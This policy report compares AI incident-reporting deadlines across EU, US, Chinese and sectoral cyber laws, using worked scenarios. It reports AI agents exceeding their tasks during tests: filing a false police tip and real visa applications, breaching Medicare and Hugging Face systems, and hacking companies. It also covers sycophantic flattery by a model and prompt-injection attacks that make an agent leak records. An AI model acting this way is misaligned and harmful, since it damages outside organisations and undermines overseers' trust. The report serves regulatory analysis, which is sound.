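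The Code doesn't bind such a provider, but it could still influence how the AI Office judges a delay. If competitors regularly report intrusions within five days, a provider that takes a month will find it hard to explain why it needed longer. Even a prompt report can be inadequate. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta.

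Article 73 sets separate deadlines for high-risk AI systems. The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 has no category for cybersecurity breaches.

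One event can trigger both deadlines. Suppose a recruitment company's software, classed as a high-risk system, unlawfully rejects hundreds of applicants because of a fault in its underlying model. The recruitment company may have to report to a national authority within 15 days. The model's developer reports to the AI Office, but under the Code the developer's 15 days begin only when it learns that its model was involved. If the recruitment company takes a month to contact the developer, the AI Office could learn of the fault a month after the national authority did.

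### State deadlines

California requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours when their laws take effect at the start of 2027, according to Fischer and Presta.

The three laws share a definition of an incident, so from January a developer covered by all of them will have to report within 72 hours. California's 15-day limit will matter mainly to companies that the other two laws don't cover. California's 24-hour rule will remain the shortest deadline.

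### The federal demand for immediate disclosure

In early August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a framework for overseeing the most powerful models. It included no process for publicly reporting incidents that happen before a model's release, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

The administration became stricter on 9 October, after Anthropic told officials that its models had misused government websites during tests. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had formed the month before, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement, which describes this process as "not optional".

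The legal force of the demand is doubtful. The statement cites no statute, doesn't define an incident and doesn't explain when "immediately" begins. Curi and colleagues point out that it also leaves enforcement and penalties unclear. It mentions a memorandum of understanding with AI companies, but Eastland (2026) reports in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* that the accord they signed in September is nonbinding. A two-week delay in reporting would therefore probably not break federal law by itself.

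Companies may comply anyway, because the government can pressure them in other ways. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and one of the task force's leaders, has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

Michael is also responsible for designing the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. The meeting started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI.

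Later announcements have relied more on encouragement. In November the task force urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for a year to encourage more reporting. On 3 December the Justice Department issued a memo that expects companies to detect and fix problems quickly but creates no new legal regime for AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). None of these steps, as reported, sets a reporting deadline in days.

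### Deadlines borrowed from other laws

Many other countries rely on reporting duties written for other purposes. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have influence over how companies use AI but no frontier developer of their own. The study covers rules on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions it found are in binding law, and four in five of the public bodies involved have mandates that predate general-purpose AI.

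Incident reports in these jurisdictions usually go through channels set up under older regulatory regimes. The duty to report tends to fall on businesses that use AI, such as online platforms and firms that already had a regulator, rather than on the model's developer.

When an AI incident must be reported under rules that were not written for AI, those rules also set the deadline. For example, a bank might have to tell its supervisor within hours that its payment system has failed, whatever the cause, while the developer of the AI model that caused the failure has no deadline. The supervisor would hear about the failure quickly but might not learn that forty other banks use the same model.

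Schwab and colleagues also find gaps that an earlier comparison of California's law with the AI Act had identified. The rules don't require reports of near misses, and they have no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report. They also provide no way to escalate a case on the ground that the harm would be irreversible. This last gap matters for deadlines because some harms, such as the publication of stolen medical records, can't be undone.

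### One intrusion under each clock

Suppose a developer is testing an agent built on a model it already sells in Europe and the United States. On day 0 the agent breaks into a delivery company's servers and copies customer files. On day 20 a monitoring tool raises an alert, and an engineer confirms the same day that somebody entered the delivery company's servers from the developer's network. The engineer suspects a human hacker. On day 26 the logs show that the agent did it.

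The table below shows when the first report would be due. It assumes that the incident meets every rule's threshold, that the New York and Illinois laws are already in force, and that their deadlines start running at the same moment as California's. All days are calendar days.

| Rule | Limit | Due if awareness begins with the alert | Due if awareness begins with the link to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
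| US federal demand | Immediately | Day 20 | Day 26 |
| California, if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | Day 21 | Day 27 |
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours | Day 23 | Day 29 |
| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Day 25 | Day 31 |
| California, other critical safety incidents | 15 days | Day 35 | Day 41 |
| AI Act, Article 73, if the agent were a high-risk system | 15 days | Day 35 | Day 41 |
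| AI Act, Article 55, for providers outside the Code | Without undue delay | No fixed day | No fixed day |

Under the Code, the report is due on day 31, unless the engineer already had good reason to suspect the agent on day 20. In California, the deadline runs from when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, which by definition involves a frontier model, so the more natural reading is that the report is due on day 41. Article 73 is harder to interpret. A serious incident must involve an AI system, so the developer could argue that it wasn't aware of one until day 26, but an authority could reply that the developer had known about the break-in since day 20.

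If the Code applies and the developer sends its first report on day 31, updates are due by days 59 and 87. If the developer completes its corrective measures on day 90, the final report is due by day 150.

The choice of deadline affects the date of the report less than the delay before the deadline starts to run. Replacing the Code's five days with New York's 72 hours would bring the report forward by two days, whereas the developer could have reported six days earlier by checking on day 20 whether its own agent was responsible. That check may be difficult if many agents share a network and the logs don't record which agent made each connection, but the developer controls what it logs.

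### Three late notices

In three cases from 2026, a developer's model acted on a government website and the agency didn't hear about it for weeks or months. Probably none of these cases met the reporting thresholds in existing AI laws, but they show how much sooner a reporting deadline could alert agencies.

| Incident | Time before the company noticed | Time from discovery to notice | Saved by a 72-hour limit |
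|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days | 6 days |
| US visa applications | 4 to 5 months for the first; 1 to 2 months for the rest | About 10 days | About a week |
| Australian Medicare portal | About 1 to 3 months | About a month | About 27 days |

The police case began with a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. It filled in the form as though it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and shut down the automated testing process responsible, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). CBS News'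 *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) confirms that the company told the police on 7 October.

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the incident. A 72-hour limit starting at discovery would have cut the total from 81 days to 75, and a 15-day limit would not have shortened it. Reporting six days earlier would not have helped the police much, because their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. For the same reason, Anthropic could not have found the tip by reading police or media reports, which the Code of Practice asks signatories to do.

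*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed one application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. The State Department processed none of them, and Anthropic notified the department on 8 October.

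Anthropic found the visa applications in late September. If it found them on the same day as the police tip, it took ten days to notify the department, and a 72-hour limit would have shortened that by seven days. Earlier detection would have helped much more. If Anthropic had noticed the single application in May within a few weeks, it could have corrected the test before the model filed the other 19.

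A deadline would have helped most in the Medicare case. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before emailing a general public inbox. A 72-hour deadline would have cut the total delay by roughly a fifth to two fifths, depending on the exact dates in June and September.

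OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Staged reporting is meant to prevent this kind of delay. The public inbox shows that a deadline also needs a named recipient, since a company could otherwise meet it by sending a notice to an address that nobody checks.

The Code's reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities in the EU. They don't go to the organisation whose computers the agent entered, so even a punctual report might have left the Australian government uninformed. The US task force went further and told Anthropic to be open with the affected organisations and the public as well. Companies don't always volunteer that information. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only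 when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

### Fast notices and periodic reports

The number of incidents is a good reason for the periodic reports that Arnold and Llerena suggest. Schwab and colleagues report that in ten evaluation runs, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. At that rate, a developer that ran 50 such evaluations a month would have to send about 95 notices a month. Those ten runs may not be typical, but even at a tenth of that rate, one company would send more than a hundred notices a year.

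Many of these notices would describe events like the police tip, which did little damage. An official could learn more from one table than from a hundred separate emails. The table would show how often agents submit real forms during tests, and after which changes to the tests they stop. A company with three months to prepare a report can also check its facts and remove duplicates.

The drawback of periodic reporting is delay. If companies report every quarter and discover incidents evenly throughout the year, each incident waits about 45 days on average before the report is due. The delay for any one incident depends on when in the quarter the company happens to discover it. Anthropic discovered the police tip two days before the end of a quarter, so a quarterly report could have included it almost immediately. If Anthropic had discovered it on 1 October, it could have gone unreported until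 the end of December.

A regulator studying trends can wait that long, but a hospital whose passwords an agent has copied needs to change them quickly. Unless it hears soon, it may also delete the logs that would show what the agent did. The affected organisation should therefore hear within days in almost every case, whether or not the incident is serious enough to report to a regulator. The developer often doesn't know how serious it is. OpenAI could see what its agent had done, but the Australian government was better placed to judge how sensitive the data was.

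The regulator needs an equally fast notice only when it can act on it, for instance if the agent still has access or has used a security hole found in many companies' systems. Periodic summaries are usually enough for sandbox escapes that never reach an outsider's computer.

Fast notices to victims have a legal drawback as well as a risk of error. Hoefer warns that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. A company with 72 hours to write a notice may therefore let its lawyers remove most of the detail. A standard form would help if it required only which system the agent entered, when, which accounts it used and whether it still has access.

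Anthropic's experience shows why a deadline that starts at discovery can discourage companies from looking for incidents. The company found the visa applications and the police tip through an internal review of its models' behaviour, and the police and the White House then criticised it for reporting late. A company that had not done such a review would not have discovered the incidents, so its deadline would never have started. A shorter deadline slightly strengthens the incentive not to look.

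Regular checks of the outside systems that test agents contact would reduce this problem. If the law had required Anthropic to check monthly, it could have found the police tip by 18 August at the latest, 41 days earlier than it did. A 72-hour reporting limit would have saved six days.

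## Reporting rules for cyber incidents and exploited software flaws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is a product-safety law for "products with digital elements", which are software and hardware that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must generally repair security flaws in such a product for at least five years. Most of the law applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026.

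Other cybersecurity laws require organisations such as banks and power companies to report attacks on their own systems. Lawmakers wrote nearly all of these rules with human attackers in mind, so they fit some AI incidents much better than others.

### Exploited flaws and severe incidents

The CRA requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a vulnerability is actively exploited if an attacker is reliably known to have used it against a system without the owner's permission. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could let malicious code into the product or its users' systems. For example, an attacker who breaks into a manufacturer's update server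 could send malicious code to every customer, so the manufacturer should report the break-in even if no malicious update went out.

Neither trigger requires anyone to have suffered a loss. A manufacturer must report a flaw that a criminal used to enter one customer's computer, even if the criminal took nothing, but it doesn't have to report the flaw if its own engineers find and repair it first. The CRA therefore requires a report later than a rule based on defects alone would, but earlier than the AI Act, which requires one of its listed harms to have occurred.

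Whether an attack on an AI model counts as exploitation depends on whether the owner of the affected system permitted it. If hidden text in an email makes a bank's agent forward private files, the attacker has exploited the flaw that let the agent obey the email, because the bank gave no permission. A criminal who downloads a model and tricks it into writing malicious code on his own computer owns the system, so this isn't exploitation. If an agent breaks into a supplier's server unprompted, the vulnerability trigger doesn't fit because there is no malicious actor. The incident trigger doesn't fit well either, since the supplier isn't a user of the agent.

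### What a manufacturer has to send

The CRA uses staged reporting, and the first stage is very short.

| Report | Due | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after awareness | The manufacturer, the product and a title; for an incident, whether the company suspects a malicious or unlawful act |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after awareness | The nature of the flaw or incident, the measures taken so far and what users can do |
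| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | The severity, the impact and details of the fix |
| Final report on an incident | One month after the fuller notification | The severity, the impact and the likely root cause |

An engineer could write the early warning in a few minutes, so a 24-hour limit is realistic even for a company still fighting off an attacker.

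Under guidance that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment gives it reasonable certainty that someone is exploiting the flaw or that a severe incident has occurred, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. A strange log entry isn't enough. Awareness begins earlier under medical device law, when the first employee hears of an event. The later start spares companies from reporting every false alarm, but a slow assessment also postpones the deadline, so the 24-hour limit ensures fast reporting only if companies assess alerts promptly.

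The duty also covers products already on the market. A manufacturer must report the exploitation of a flaw in software it sold in 2024 if it learned of the exploitation after the duty began. This matters for AI because people can keep using a downloaded model for years after its developer has moved on to a new one.

### The reporting platform since September

Manufacturers file reports on the Single Reporting Platform, a website that ENISA opened on the day the duty began. A manufacturer sends each report to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of one EU country, usually the one where it makes most decisions about its products' security. ENISA normally receives a copy at once, and the CSIRT passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes this as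 a system in which manufacturers report only once.

*ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) notes that when the platform opened, companies had to type each report into a web form because their own software couldn't submit it, and that the platform accepted no voluntary reports of near misses. If a company chooses the wrong CSIRT, the report may be invalid and the company has to file again. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, company representatives also can't see each other's drafts, so an early warning can sit unfinished if the person writing it falls ill.

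The platform's countdown didn't match the legal deadline either. The law gives companies 72 hours from awareness to send the fuller notification, but at launch the platform gave them 48 hours from the early warning. The countdown was therefore correct only for companies that took the full 24 hours to send the warning. A company that sent it after two hours would have seen a due date at hour 50, which is 22 hours too early.

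The cause was that the form had no field for when a company became aware of an exploited vulnerability, and for incidents it recorded the time of detection instead. Some American device reports also lack the dates needed to tell whether they were late, but when the EU's platform launched, this problem affected every report of an exploited vulnerability. ENISA planned to add the field in a later release, and companies can keep their own record in the meantime.

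It is too early to say how well manufacturers are complying. ENISA has until September 2028 to publish its first report on trends. According to ComplexDiscovery, the law's maximum fines appear to apply only from December 2027, so companies may take the duty less seriously at first.

### Downloaded models, apps and hosted models

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, explains that the CRA covers software that users download, install or otherwise receive to run on their own systems, but generally not software that runs remotely. The Commission has said it may publish guidance on how the CRA interacts with the AI Act. Until it does, how the CRA applies to AI models has to be inferred from these general rules.

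A model that customers buy to run on their own computers is probably a product under the CRA. The law defines software as computer code, and a developer could object that a model's weights are numbers rather than code. But the weights do nothing without the code that runs them, and developers usually supply the two together.

Models that are free to download are harder to classify. Free and open-source software doesn't count as being on the market if its maker charges nothing for it, unless the maker uses it to earn money from other products or services. A developer that gives away its weights to attract customers to its paid hosting service might therefore count as a manufacturer. A company that offers both a free and a paid version has the lighter duties of an open-source "steward" for the free one, and stewards don't have to report until December 2027.

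Software qualifies as open source only if its source code is publicly available and its licence lets everyone use, modify and redistribute it freely. Many developers publish a model's weights but not the code and data that produced them, and some licences forbid certain uses. Such models may not qualify, so a developer that forbids dangerous uses could have a stricter duty to report than one that allows any use.

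An app installed on a phone or computer is a product, whether or not it contains AI. The app's "remote data processing" is also covered if the app needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it. When a developer's own chatbot app sends questions to the developer's servers, the hosted model is therefore probably part of the product. When a small firm's app uses another company's model over the internet, the firm must report flaws in its app but is probably not responsible for the model.

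A model that people use only through a website or a programming interface is generally outside the CRA, so its developer may have no duty under it. If the developer also offers a phone app, the same model on the same servers could be covered when a customer uses the app but not when the customer uses a browser. That developer would find it simplest to report any attack on the shared servers.

### Significant incidents under NIS2

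NIS2 is an EU directive on the security of essential services, including energy, transport, health care, water and digital infrastructure. It applies mostly to medium-sized and large organisations, and national laws put it into effect. Organisations must report any incident that has a significant impact on their services. Under Article 23, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people.

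An organisation has 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notification and one month after that to send a final report. If it is still dealing with the attack when the final report is due, it sends a progress report instead. A hospital that loses access to its patient records has to report the incident regardless of whether the attacker was a person, an AI agent or a person using one, because the test depends on the effect on the hospital.

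"Significant" is vague, so in 2024 the Commission adopted specific criteria, some of them numerical, for cloud providers, data centres, search engines and some other digital businesses. An incident is significant if, for instance, it could cost the company more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower, or if the company's trade secrets were or could be stolen.

The trade-secret criterion could fill a large gap in AI law. If a spy copied the unreleased weights of a developer covered by NIS2, the developer would have lost one of its most valuable secrets and would have to send an early warning within 24 hours. California, New York and Illinois require a report of such a theft only if it leads to death or injury. But NIS2 doesn't name AI developers. A developer that sells access to hosted models could be a cloud provider, since its customers share a large pool of computing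 power on demand, though it could argue that it sells answers rather than computing power. A developer that only publishes weights would have a stronger case that NIS2 doesn't cover it.

### DORA's numbers and its treatment of repeated incidents

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) instead of NIS2's reporting rules. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, list some of its thresholds:

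- more than 10% of users or more than 100,000 clients affected;
- a duration of more than 24 hours;
- effects in two or more EU countries;
- a financial impact of more than €100,000.

Under DORA, an incident that affects a critical service is "major", and must be reported, if it crosses at least two thresholds. A malicious break-in to the systems behind such a service is also major if it could lead to data loss, even if it doesn't cross two thresholds. The firm must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

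DORA also requires firms to report incidents as one if they have the same apparent root cause, happen at least twice in six months and together meet the test for a major incident. Suppose an AI agent that handles payments at a large bank fails four times between January and May. Each failure lasts an hour, affects 30,000 clients in one country and costs €30,000, so none crosses a threshold on its own. Together they affect 120,000 clients and cost €120,000, which crosses two thresholds.

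This rule would be useful for AI because one faulty model can cause many small incidents. Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria for escalating AI incidents on ten cases and found that assessing events individually missed harms that build up. In one case, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour at its peak. Under their scale, the images counted as a severe incident only when assessed together. Neither the AI Act nor California's law has a working rule for adding up such cases.

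A bank can apply DORA's numerical thresholds because it knows its clients and losses, but an AI developer often knows neither, since its model may run inside thousands of other companies' products. It could instead count sessions, customer companies or the outside systems that its agents entered. Grouping incidents also depends on recognising a common cause. Failures before and after an update may look like different faults when they have the same cause, or like the same fault when the update introduced a new one.

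### The unfinished American rule

The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its reporting requirement isn't in force yet. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed a detailed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

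Companies in critical infrastructure will then have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident, starting when they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The proposed rule would cover a substantial loss of data or service, serious harm to safety systems, and intrusions through a supplier, such as a cloud provider. The last category would suit AI well, because a company could have to report an attack that reached it through a hosted model. But many commenters asked CISA for a narrower scope, so the final rule may differ. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as saying that "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements.

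CISA published a new reporting form on 9 November. Organisations use it to indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and to describe what they observed using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. Standard terms help analysts connect reports from different victims. An AI agent that misuses a password its company gave it would be hard to place in these categories. It behaves rather like an untrustworthy employee, but an analyst who reads "insider threat" will look for a person.

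### One hour in China

China has much shorter deadlines. Under national measures in force since November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure must report a relatively serious incident within one hour. Most other network operators have four hours. Operators can report what they know at first and add the rest later, but must submit a full review within 30 days after dealing with the incident. The measures cover harm from software defects as well as attacks, so damage that an AI agent caused to its operator's network by mistake could be reportable.

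A notice sent one hour after detection could arrive while an attack is still under way. OpenAI's agents did much of their damage to Hugging Face within 13 hours. An EU-style warning at hour 24 could have come too late to stop them, but a one-hour notice might have helped if the victim had detected the attack quickly.

Companies would struggle to decide within an hour whether an incident is serious enough to report. One of the Chinese criteria is a leak of more than a million people's personal data, and few could count the affected people that fast. Some would report every alarm to be safe, and others would wait until they were certain. A short deadline works better with a trigger that staff can see immediately, such as an outsider gaining administrator access to a hospital's network.

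### Who reports when the model is target, tool or source

Most cybersecurity laws place the duty to report on the organisation that suffered the attack or the manufacturer of the flawed product, and the developer of an AI model may be neither.

| The model's role | Example | Who probably has to report under EU cyber law | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A thief copies weights from a developer's servers | The developer, if it counts as a cloud provider | Any report, if NIS2 doesn't cover the developer |
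| Target | Hidden text takes over an agent in a bank's installed software | The bank and the software's manufacturer | A report from the developer of a hosted model |
| Tool | A criminal uses a hosted model to attack a hospital | The hospital | The developer's logs |
| Source | A developer's agent breaks into another company unprompted | The other company, if NIS2 covers it and the effect is significant | A report from the developer |

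When an AI model is used to attack a hospital, the hospital can meet its NIS2 deadline with a truthful report that doesn't mention AI, because an attack by a person would look much the same. The model's developer may see the attack in its logs, but it has no incident to report under NIS2 because nobody has broken into its systems or interrupted its service. The same official may therefore never see both the hospital's report and the developer's evidence.

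Knowledge was divided in the same way in the Hugging Face breach, where the model was the source of the attack. OpenAI did not identify the agents as its own until five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, so a report from the victim in the first 24 hours could not have named the developer. OpenAI had the most important information but the weakest duty under cyber law, because its own services had not suffered a disruption that NIS2 would clearly cover.

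Sometimes nobody has to report an AI-assisted cyberattack. Suppose a criminal downloads a model, removes its safeguards and uses it to steal designs from a 20-person engineering firm. NIS2 doesn't normally apply to such a small company, and the firm doesn't have to file a data-protection report if the thief took no personal data. The model's developer has no logs of the attack because the model ran on the criminal's computer. If the criminal got in with a password that an employee had given away, there may be no exploited product flaw to report either.

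Gomez and colleagues argue that developers should report some events even when no harm is confirmed, because they can see the danger but not what happens outside their own systems. They compare this with the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. Their short list includes the theft of model weights and the developer's loss of control over a model. Such a rule would give the developer in the source case its own duty to report. It would help less when attackers use a model to build tools, since they often disguise requests for malicious code as ordinary security work. A workable duty might start when a developer has good evidence that a customer used its model to enter an identifiable organisation's systems.

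### One intrusion and five EU duties

Suppose a software firm sells a loan-assessment program that banks install on their own servers. The program's agent uses a model hosted by another company, which has signed the EU's Code of Practice. An attacker hides instructions in a loan application. The agent follows them and sends the attacker 120,000 customers' records.

The bank discovers the theft at 09:00 on Monday and classifies it as a major incident at 15:00. The bank tells the software firm at 10:00 on Tuesday, and the firm immediately confirms that an attacker has exploited a flaw in its program. The firm needs until 10:00 on Friday to establish what part the model played in the attack and tell the model's developer.

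| Who reports | Rule | Recipient | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | DORA | Financial supervisor | Monday, 19:00 |
| Software firm | Cyber Resilience Act | National CSIRT and ENISA | Wednesday, 10:00 |
| Bank | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Data protection authority | Thursday, 09:00 |
| Model developer | Code of Practice, if this is a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | The following Wednesday |
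| Software firm | AI Act, Article 73, if this is a serious incident | National market surveillance authority | Within 15 days |

The authorities need different information. The financial supervisor wants to know whether the bank can still make loans, while the data protection authority is concerned with the customers. Only the software firm's report would lead directly to warnings for other banks that use the same program. But several people have to describe the same theft on different forms while they are trying to contain it that week, and the authorities may struggle to tell that the reports concern one event. A shared case number would help more than identical questions.

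Article 73 reduces duplicate reporting for several kinds of high-risk AI system, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If the provider already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, it has to report only infringements of fundamental rights obligations under the AI Act. A similar exception applies to AI in medical devices.

It is unclear how much this exception would help the software firm. The AI Act doesn't list the laws that count as equivalent, and a report about an exploited flaw isn't obviously equivalent to one about harm. The bank's duties under DORA don't help the firm, because the exception depends on the provider's own duties. Even if the exception applied, the theft of 120,000 people's financial records could infringe their fundamental rights, and such infringements are the one category that stays reportable. Article 55, which applies to the model's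 developer, has no such exception.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. ENISA would run it, building on the CRA's platform, and companies could use it for reports under NIS2, DORA, the GDPR and two other laws. The package would also extend the GDPR's deadline for reporting breaches from 72 to 96 hours and require reports only for breaches that pose a high risk to the people affected. Companies can't use the entry point yet, because the proposal must first become law and ENISA would then have 18 months to set it up.

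In the loan example, the bank could then send both of its reports through one website. The deadlines and thresholds in DORA and the GDPR would remain different, so the bank's lawyers would still have to apply two tests. The proposal doesn't include the AI Act, so the AI Office would have to find out separately that the report it received and the bank's reports concern the same theft.

### Keeping a flaw secret until someone can fix it

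Cybersecurity rules separate notifying the authorities from notifying the public, because a public warning about an unpatched flaw can help attackers. Product-safety law rarely needs this separation.

Under the CRA, the CSIRT that receives a report can delay passing it to other countries if doing so would create a greater security risk. In very exceptional cases, such as when wider circulation would create an imminent and high cybersecurity risk, a manufacturer can ask in its 72-hour notification about an exploited flaw for ENISA to receive only limited details at first. The manufacturer must still report on time in both cases. ENISA adds a vulnerability to its public database only after a fix exists and the manufacturer agrees.

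Confidential reporting suits AI flaws that criminals could copy in minutes, such as a phrase that makes an agent ignore its instructions. The same phrase may work on several companies' models, so an authority could quietly warn their developers first. But a bank that doesn't know about the flaw can't switch off the affected agent. Every official who receives the report could also leak it, and some governments might exploit the flaw themselves. The risk of government exploitation grows when companies have to report flaws that nobody has attacked yet. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the government within two days of learning about them, whether or not anyone has exploited them.

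The EU requires a report only after an attacker has exploited a flaw, which keeps a large collection of unused flaws out of government hands. But if attackers could use a flaw against thousands of AI agents at once, waiting for the first successful attack may be too late. A possible compromise is to require reports before exploitation only for flaws that give an attacker control of an agent with access to critical systems, and to let the developer leave out the exact wording of the attack.

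### When there is no clean patch

An update can often fix an ordinary software flaw, but no single line of code makes a language model follow hidden instructions in an email. The developer can add a filter or train the model to ignore such instructions, but this usually only makes an attack less likely to succeed.

Suppose a filter reduces an attack's chance of success from 20% to 1% per attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

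1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 300. A person typing each message might give up, but a program can send 300 emails in a few seconds. The filter is useful, particularly if it also blocks anyone who keeps trying, but telling customers that the flaw is gone would be wrong.

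This causes two problems for the CRA's deadlines. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. If a weak filter counts as a mitigating measure, the manufacturer could send its final report while the attack still often works, and the platform doesn't allow changes after that. If only a real repair counted, the final report might never be due. Confidential treatment could also last indefinitely while everyone waited for a patch.

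Downloaded models are even harder to fix, because a developer can publish a better version but can't change the copies people already have. Fixing one weakness may also create another, because further training can change behaviour that worked before.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because a harmful attack on an agent usually requires more than a model that can be tricked. The loan program could leak 120,000 records because its agent read text from strangers, had access to every customer's file and could send data to an outside address. The software firm can remove the outside connection or require an employee's approval for each transfer. Engineers can test these ordinary repairs, which work even if the model can still be tricked. The drawback is that an agent that needs approval saves the customer less work.

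A report on an AI flaw should therefore describe what the agent could reach as well as the weakness in the model. It should also give the attack's success rate before and after the fix, with the number of attempts, so that readers can tell what "mitigated" means. Updates at fixed intervals would help when there is no clear end date. The EU's Code of Practice already requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and the same schedule could apply to a weakness that a developer has reduced but not removed.

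## Identifying the model when it has changed since release

Suppose a bank reports that its AI agent leaked customer records a few days after the model's developer replaced the weights and a software supplier rewrote the agent's instructions. If the report gives only the product's name, officials can't tell whether one of these changes caused the leak or whether a later update has already fixed it. They also can't tell which other banks, if any, still run the same weights and instructions and need a warning.

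Medical devices and cars also contain software that changes after sale. Their regulators ask for the software version when a company reports an incident, and medical device regulators have rules on when a changed product needs a new identifier.

### Identifiers for medical devices

The FDA's *Unique Device Identification System* (2013) requires most medical devices to carry a unique device identifier (UDI) on the label and packaging, in both plain text and scannable form. The company also enters the product's details in an FDA database. A UDI consists of a device identifier, which shows the version or model, and a production identifier, which shows the individual item or batch, for instance by serial number.

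The rule in FindLaw's *Changes that require use of a new device identifier* (2025) requires a company to assign a new device identifier when a change "results in a new version or model". Related rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, prohibit a company from giving a discontinued version's identifier to another device. If the company brings back the old version unchanged, it may reuse the old identifier.

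These rules would suit AI models well. Developers sometimes undo an update, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after a new version of its GPT-4o model flattered users excessively. If the restored version kept its old identifier, analysts could combine incidents from before the update and after its reversal. The rules would also exclude a name such as "latest" as an identifier, since it may refer to one model in May and another in June.

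The US eCFR defines a version or model as all devices whose specifications, performance, size and composition are "within limits set by the labeler", usually the manufacturer. This is a weakness because an AI developer with the same freedom could treat a year of updates as one version.

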